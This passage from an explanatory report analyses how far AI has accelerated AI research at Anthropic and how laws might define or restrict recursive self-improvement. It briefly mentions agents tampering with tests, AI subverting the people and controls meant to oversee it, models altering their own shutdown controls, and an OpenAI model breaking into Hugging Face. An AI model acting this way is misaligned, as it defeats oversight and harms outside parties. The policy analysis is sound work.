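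The result also depends heavily on assumptions about research. If algorithms normally improve tenfold a year instead of threefold, they already account for most of the growth, and doubling the overall pace takes about 6 times the labour instead of 9. The 9 would also fall, to 4.5, if Anthropic had doubled its compute for experiments beyond the usual growth. But if compute and labour are poor substitutes, 9 times may be far too little. For example, if extra labour could never do more than double the pace of algorithmic progress, Anthropic's overall pace could rise to at most 1.5 times its old pace, and about half of METR's acceleration would need another explanation.

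The calculation holds only if each extra point on AECI takes about the same proportional increase in effective compute. If Anthropic found an easy way to gain points on well-specified tasks, its scores could rise twice as fast without its researchers becoming nearly nine times as productive.

### Eight times as much code

A more direct way to estimate researcher uplift is to measure what researchers produce. In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. In a research note that July, METR's Thomas Kwa (2026) examined what this increase implies about uplift, and stressed that some of his colleagues disagree with his conclusion.

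Kwa assumes that researchers used to spend half their time coding and that AI helps only with coding. A Cobb-Douglas function with equal weights for code and other work then gives an uplift of √8, or about 2.8.

The total uplift hardly changes if code and other work combine in a different way. If extra code is of little use without more thinking, researchers would spend less time coding as it got easier. They could then have produced eight times as much code only if AI made them about 23 times as fast at coding. The time they saved would go into other work, for a total uplift of 2.75. If extra code can easily replace other work, researchers would spend nearly all their time coding. A 4.2-fold speedup in coding would then be enough to produce eight times as much code, and the total uplift would be about 3.1.

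The bigger problem is that a line of code may now accomplish less than it used to. In a METR experiment from early 2025, developers wrote between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines for the same kind of task when they could use AI. If the true figure is about 1.8, Anthropic's eightfold increase shrinks to 4.4-fold. With that adjustment, the version of Kwa's model in which AI helps less with the most important code gives an uplift of about 2.

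People also use AI to write code they would never have bothered to write by hand. Kwa's examples from METR include a diagram of all the dependencies in a project and a complete second statistical analysis for a single check. Such code is useful, but counting lines overstates its value. Kwa's colleague Nate Rush thinks that after both corrections the real increase might be closer to 2.5 times, which by Kwa's first formula would be an uplift of only about 1.6. Kwa himself estimates an uplift of about 2.5, or more if AI also helps with work other than coding.

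But verbosity can't explain the whole trend. Code per person rose from 2.5 times the old level at the end of 2025 to 5.8 times in the next quarter and 8 times in the quarter after that. AI already wrote most of the code at the start of that period, and the newer models do not seem much wordier than the old ones.

Anthropic said in April that it was well short of a doubling, but that claim was about overall progress, so it is compatible with an uplift of 2.5 or more. Kwa cites a formula from Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, that gives labour a weight of 0.55 and compute 0.45. With those weights, doubling research output takes an uplift of about 3.5. Cotra's figures are much higher, mainly because Cotra's calculation requires algorithms to improve three times as fast, to make up for training compute that has not accelerated.

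### What staff report

When Anthropic surveyed its staff in the spring of 2026, a typical answer was that AI made them about four times as productive. By October, staff voting with emoji reactions in informal Slack polls put the figure at 12 for the company's most capable internal model. Cotra notes that this is surprisingly close to her own figure of 10. But the agreement is weak support, because her method could have turned METR's range into any figure from 3 to 25. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence.

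People are often wrong about their own speed. In METR's early-2025 experiment, developers believed AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them about 20% slower. Most of them were new to the tools, unlike Anthropic's staff. But staff may still estimate their speedup from the tasks AI does best and forget the time they lost to an agent's mistakes.

Outside estimates from the spring were much lower than fourfold. *My picture of the present in AI*, written just before Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, estimated that AI made research engineering at OpenAI and Anthropic about 1.6 times as fast. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project took the staff survey into account and still estimated that AI only doubled the speed of coding.

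Greenblatt expected AI to speed up progress in 2026 by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3, according to Mowshowitz. If he meant the output of research, his weights imply an uplift of no more than about 1.6, well below the fourfold figure. METR's assessment counts against that forecast, but it does not show that the staff were right in the spring, because the uplift could have been 2 in April and much higher by October.

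The formula for a doubling also works in reverse, to show how fast overall progress should be for a given uplift:

| Estimate of researcher uplift | Uplift | Implied pace of overall progress |
|---|---|---|
| *My picture of the present in AI*, early 2026 | 1.6 | 1.1 times |
| Kwa, second quarter of 2026 | 2.5 | 1.3 times |
| Anthropic's staff survey, spring 2026 | 4 | 1.5 times |
| Anthropic's staff polls, October 2026 | 12 | 2.2 times |

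Only the October polls imply a doubling, and they are the weakest evidence in the table. The trend in what staff report may be more useful than the level. If people exaggerated by a factor of two both times, the true uplift went from 2 to 6, and overall progress from 1.2 to 1.7 times the old pace. That would put Anthropic below its threshold in October but approaching it quickly. Even this is doubtful, because staff may not have exaggerated to the same degree in an emoji poll as in a proper survey.

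### Better things to measure

Chan and colleagues had proposed other measures in their March 2026 paper on tracking the automation of AI research. They wanted companies and independent organisations to track how much of the work AI does and how this affects progress and human oversight. They argued that test scores, the most common kind of evidence, may not reflect how far companies have automated their work.

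One of their measures is how researchers divide their time. This would help interpret the code count, because Kwa had to guess how much of the day Anthropic's staff spend coding. If the share has fallen from 50% to 17%, the strong-complements version of his model is about right, and AI must have made coding some 23 times as fast. If the share has risen to 95%, the speed-up is closer to 4 times. Knowing how long staff now spend reviewing agents' work would also help, since a team that writes code in an hour and checks it for two days has gained less than its output suggests.

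Another measure is the share of R&D spending that goes to capital, such as chips and the AI systems that run on them, instead of wages. If AI systems replace researchers, this share should rise. It would also rise if a company bought more chips for a larger training run, so it would be most useful alongside a breakdown of what the chips are for. METR ruled out compute as the explanation partly because it could look at training compute and headcount together.

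Chan and colleagues also propose counting incidents in which AI systems subvert the people or controls meant to oversee them. These incidents have no direct connection with the pace of progress, since a company could double its pace without a single one, while agents at a slower company might regularly tamper with its tests. For the same reason, Chan and colleagues want to know whether AI speeds up safety research as much as capabilities research, and whether people can still check the work as the amount grows.

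Most of these figures would be little help to a competitor. Another company would not learn how to train a better model from knowing that Anthropic's researchers spend a third of their time reviewing code, so Anthropic could publish such a number without revealing the methods it wanted METR to keep secret.

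## Could a law use this threshold?

In the autumn of 2026, members of Congress proposed banning AI that improves AI. They ran into the same problems of definition and measurement as the companies, with much heavier penalties attached. Anthropic could write that it "may imminently meet" its own threshold without deciding whether it had, but a judge considering whether to fine a company or imprison its managers would need a definite answer.

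### What a legal trigger needs

A legal trigger is the fact that brings a duty or a ban into force. Outsiders must be able to verify it. A speed limit works because police can measure a car's speed without the driver's help, but nobody outside an AI company can see how it trains its models unless the company lets them in. The trigger must also come early enough for safeguards to be useful. It should exclude ordinary software work, so that a web designer who uses a coding agent doesn't need a licence. And a company shouldn't be able to avoid it by changing what it measures or reports while continuing the same research.

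How well a trigger must meet these needs depends on the consequences. A vague trigger is tolerable if crossing it only requires a report to a government office, but not if misjudging it can lead to prison.

### Any AI contribution

A law could most easily test whether AI took any part in building a new AI system. That test would cover every dangerous case, but also all the harmless ones. Legislators could exempt people such as web designers by applying the law only to companies that train very large models. Every frontier company would still violate it immediately, so the law would effectively ban AI companies from using AI in their work.

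The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, comes close to this. Their summary of the bill defines superintelligence partly as AI that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, which is closer to what most people call AGI. The bill would permanently ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency has set rules. Individuals who broke the law could face up to 20 years in prison.

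The ban also covers "precursor" traits, meaning any that could lead to superintelligence, and the bill lists six. According to Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), the first is an ability to "automate or greatly accelerate the process of artificial intelligence research and development". Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) mentions another relevant to self-improvement, a system's ability to modify its own functions. The bill would bar anyone from developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system with even one of the six traits, including a company that kept the system for its own researchers.

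The threshold is early enough because it is triggered by an ability, so it could apply before anyone used the system for research. But it is unclear how much the system must be able to "automate", which could mean anything from doing one experiment without help to doing the work of the whole company.

Reason, a libertarian magazine, objects that the bill would outlaw the AI that frontier companies are developing today. People could argue about whether the doubling that METR estimated at Anthropic counts as "greatly" accelerating research, but automating research is enough for a system to qualify. The sponsors claimed when they announced the bill that today's models "can automate research to build smarter AI". Reason adds that the criminal penalties cover reckless violations as well as intentional ones.

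Casar told reporters that the bill would not pause all AI systems and that he was excited about possible medical breakthroughs. His reply doesn't address the objection, which is about the ban on traits, not the pause. Sanders gave a better reply when he argued that if the industry's leaders admit they are losing control, it is irresponsible to let them build anything more advanced. On that view, the bill is meant to cover today's frontier models.

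That position is consistent, but it makes the trait an indirect way to ban frontier models. It could also affect a hospital that runs a capable model on its own computers. The hospital would appear to possess a system with the banned ability, even if it used the model only to summarise patients' notes. The Alliance for Secure AI, which wants an enforceable deal between the United States and China, praised the sponsors for taking the danger seriously but called for "a more measured approach".

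Casar has since suggested a narrower bill. The day after METR published its estimate, he posted "Ban RSI" (recursive self-improvement). He then told a podcast that a "skinny bill" against it should be a priority in the next Congress and might win Republican support. When the interviewer asked how such a ban would work, Casar pointed to the existing bill, which mentions recursive self-improvement once and doesn't define it. A skinny bill that kept only the first precursor trait would still cover the same models.

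### Measured acceleration

A law could instead apply once AI had, say, doubled a company's rate of progress. Such a law would not cover ordinary software work or most AI companies.

A law using this threshold would be very hard to enforce. METR's team needed eleven weeks inside Anthropic, with the company's consent, and still would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3. In court, the company could cite the low figure and the government the high one from the same assessment.

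The companies also control much of what goes into the measurement. A company close to the limit could delay scoring its best internal model or change the tests in its index. If the law counted only acceleration due to AI, the company could hire several hundred researchers and credit them with more of the gains. Even if the company measured honestly, the result would come late, because it takes scores from several models to tell a faster pace from a single jump.

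Better data would help, and the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, lists what outsiders would need to know, including how a company divides its compute, how often people review each type of task, and how much better its internal models are than its public ones. IFP wants companies to publish these figures but recommends against requiring it by law. A legal threshold can't rely on voluntary figures, because a company near the threshold has the most reason to stop publishing. Confidential reports to a regulator might work, and IFP accepts that some sensitive information should go only to the government.

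Acceleration makes more sense as a reason to file a report. The AI Incident Reporting Act, a federal bill from June 2026, would require developers to report an internal model that has shown, "when unprompted", that it can "materially accelerate or automate" AI research. "Materially" is as vague as "greatly", but a company that is unsure can file the report. The word "unprompted" is a bigger problem because, read literally, it would exclude most of the automation at AI companies. For example, Anthropic's agents spent 800 hours on a research project because people told them to, so that project would not count.

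### Development without human approval

In March 2024 a group of Chinese and Western scientists met in Beijing and proposed that no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help. A law could adopt a similar rule that lets people use as much AI as they like to build AI, provided that a person approves the important steps.

Representative Ro Khanna has planned a bill, the Human Control Over AI Act, that would restrict recursive self-improvement. According to a summary reported in Stan (2026), *'Civilizational extinction risk'*, it would ban this work and any model that changes its main goals, or the controls that contain it or switch it off, without human involvement. Companies could do such work only after federal safeguards were in place and a new agency had approved it. Independent auditors inside every frontier company would report directly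 to the agency, and employees who disabled logging would face criminal penalties.

The auditors and logs matter because approval leaves a record. *How to govern self-improving AI* (Ginns, Preston and Murray, 2026) breaks fully autonomous self-improvement into four steps: AI suggests a change to itself or its successor, makes the change, tests it and adopts it. An auditor could check whether a person is involved in each step. Suppose an agent suggests a new mix of training data, writes the code and tests it on a small model. If the change can't go into the next large training run until an employee approves it, a person is still involved. The auditor can confirm this by looking at who has permission to start the run, which is much easier than working out how fast the company would have progressed without AI.

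A company could comply by having someone approve everything without reading it. An employee who receives 400 changes in an eight-hour day has 72 seconds for each. Auditors could test for this by inserting faulty changes and counting how many the employee catches. Lawmakers would also have to decide how detailed the approval must be. GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* describes the 26% of research that AI did at Anthropic as work with "only high-level supervision". A person approved the general direction of that work, but perhaps not each experiment.

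A rule requiring human approval also doesn't limit how fast AI progresses. A company could have a person approve every training run and still progress five times as fast as before, leaving the rest of society as little time to prepare as it would have without the rule. The rule is therefore better suited to keeping AI systems under human control than to keeping AI from improving faster than society can adapt.

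### Safeguards for different arrangements

The Institute for Security and Technology, a nonprofit, has started a project on these questions with a grant of $875,000. Its staff say the project responds to a lack of agreed signals for when self-improvement should bring closer monitoring. The project's page, *Recursive Self Improvement Initiative*, sets out plans to work with developers, evaluators and government bodies on risk thresholds and on procedures for systems that can modify their own behaviour.

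Jackson, who leads the project, separates the need for stronger safeguards from the definition of recursive self-improvement, and a law could do the same. Suppose two companies use the same model. At the first, the model can edit code in a sealed test environment, and an employee starts every training run. At the second, the model can start training runs itself and replace the model that the company's other agents use. The second arrangement needs stronger safeguards whether or not it counts as recursive self-improvement, and an inspector could tell the two apart by checking the model's permissions.

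Huxiu's *当AI开始自己造自己* (2026) ("When AI starts to build itself"), a column from China's *Economic Observer*, proposes a full scheme of this kind:

| Tier | What the AI system does | What the law would require |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Helps with routine development | Nothing extra |
| 2 | Optimises automatically toward a fixed goal | Isolation and logs |
| 3 | Proposes its own hypotheses and changes designs | Limits on resources and permissions, and outside tests |
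| 4 | Does most of the R&D | A special licence and continuous audits |
| 5 | Improves itself through the complete loop | In principle, no unsupervised development; the strictest safeguards and joint international assessment for any experiment |

Anthropic's agents proposed their own hypotheses in the supervision project, so that work would fall into tier 3. The company as a whole would still be below tier 4 if Claude leads about a quarter of its research. But the company decides how to count that share, which is a weakness of any measure based on how much work is automated. The column also makes a proposal that is easier to enforce, which is to split up the loop so that the same system can't both make a change and judge the result, and to require human approval for every major change.

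### Restricting what new models may do

California's SB 27, which State Senator Josh Becker introduced on December 8, 2026, would restrict frontier AI R&D without requiring anyone to detect self-improvement. *Analyzing SB 27* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) describes the bill's two main limits, which would begin on April 1, 2027. The first would cap the share of its compute that a very large developer may use for frontier AI R&D, including training, experiments and research agents. The second would make a developer wait after last changing a model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) before using the model for frontier AI R&D. During the wait, the developer could still sell, test or further train the model. The bill leaves both the percentage and the length of the wait blank.

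In Burtsev's model of self-improvement, a waiting period lengthens the delay before an improvement helps later research. This would slow the compounding but would not push the reproduction number below one. With a reproduction number of 1.2, lengthening the delay from six months to nine would increase the time it takes a company's lead to double from almost two years to almost three.

The limits apply to companies that spent over $1 billion on frontier AI R&D in the past year and have trained a model with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. This excludes ordinary software firms, and the date a model's weights last changed is fairly unambiguous. But models trained with fewer operations are exempt, and Lifland and colleagues worry that companies would do their research with new models just under the threshold. They think algorithms are probably improving fast enough for such a model to outperform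 the older, larger models that companies could use after waiting several months.

How serious this is depends on the pace of algorithmic progress. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, a new model at the limit matches one trained with ten times the compute about two years earlier. Companies would still be better off with the larger model, even after waiting a few months. If progress is much faster, as it may be once AI does more of the research, the exemption could make the waiting period nearly useless.

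There are other ways around the bill. Each developer would choose its own method of counting compute, and a startup could do the restricted research with a frontier company's newest model and pass on the results. Independent checks of the companies' compute figures would start only in October 2028, 18 months after the cap takes effect. Lifland and colleagues advised one of the bill's co-sponsors and want it to pass, so they have no reason to exaggerate these faults. They hope the bill could gain about a year, but call that quite optimistic.

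### What existing rules require

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, does not use automated AI research as a trigger. Large frontier developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, including risks from models they use only internally. They must also summarize their assessments of those internal risks for the state and report critical safety incidents within 15 days. California can fine a company up to $1 million for not following its framework. A threshold that a company includes in its framework can therefore have some legal force, although the company writes the framework and can change it.

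New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, also requires developers to publish frameworks and to report incidents within 72 hours. IFP found that both laws cover internally deployed models but require no disclosures specific to automated research. Neither law would have required OpenAI to disclose that its model had broken into Hugging Face.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, lists the ability to automate AI research among the possible sources of severe risk, and it also covers self-improvement. The code is a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Companies that sign its safety chapter must assess the risk of people losing control of their most capable models. But the code sets no level at which a company must stop. Each company defines its own risk levels and may continue only if it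 judges the risk acceptable.

The FRONTIER Act, a July 2026 bill in Congress, would also require confidential reports to the Department of Commerce on catastrophic risks from models used internally. These laws and bills would give officials more information about automated research without making any amount of it illegal.

Some of the legislators behind the state laws think more is needed. In a September 2026 letter on the New York State Assembly's website, the lead lawmakers on what they call the three strongest state laws asked frontier companies to agree on a way to pace development. They wrote that coordinated pacing is probably the only way to prevent a catastrophe.

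### The employees' letter

AI companies' own employees had asked for something similar in July, in an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". The letter asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, points out that the signatories want the means to slow down later and are not asking for a slowdown now. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reported that the signatories included senior executives. The letter had more than 1,300 signatures by August 4, when Rep. Josh Gottheimer's office announced his support.

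The letter gives little justification, so IFP assessed the three claims behind it. The first is that companies are close to fully automating AI R&D. IFP found evidence of rapid progress towards this, and noted that leaders at OpenAI and Anthropic expect full automation by 2028. A simple METR model projects that AI will automate more than 99% of AI R&D tasks by 2032. But IFP thinks full automation might only maintain the current rate of progress. Epoch AI's tests showed no recent speed-up as of August 2026, though METR's later work at Anthropic is evidence of one.

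The second claim is that automation would bring serious risks. IFP thinks it could make dangers arrive sooner and weaken human oversight. AI might gain new abilities to attack computers or design viruses before defences are ready, companies might lose control of their models, and one company might gain too much power by keeping its best models to itself. IFP calls these risks plausible if progress accelerates, but hard to evaluate with existing evidence.

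The third is that the option to pace development is a good response. IFP finds "pacing" too vague to judge and proposes a more specific version. The government would identify which kinds of automated research are likely to pose severe risks and set thresholds for them. A company that crossed one would have incentives to move staff and chips from that research to new applications, safety research or defences for society. Progress could still be much faster than it is today.

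IFP argues that setting thresholds in advance could help people who disagree about the future compromise. Someone who thinks an intelligence explosion is impossible gives up little by accepting a limit they expect no company to reach. Getting that agreement would be much harder after a company had reached the limit and stood to lose billions. IFP also fears that a government without a plan would respond to a crisis with something cruder, such as a ban on new data centres.

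IFP proposes no numbers. It wants the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal government's main AI testing body, to draft the thresholds as guidelines and to place staff inside frontier companies. Those staff could observe much of what METR needed special permission to see.

Enforcement abroad would be harder. IFP thinks the US could already enforce limits on its own companies through ordinary legal action, but doing so might put them at a disadvantage against Chinese companies. A reliable international agreement would require ways to check compliance, so IFP recommends building a data centre designed for such checks and finding ways to monitor other countries' use of AI chips. Large data centres are easier to detect from a distance than an employee's approval or a faster rate of discovery, so compliance with a treaty would be easier to check if it limited compute.
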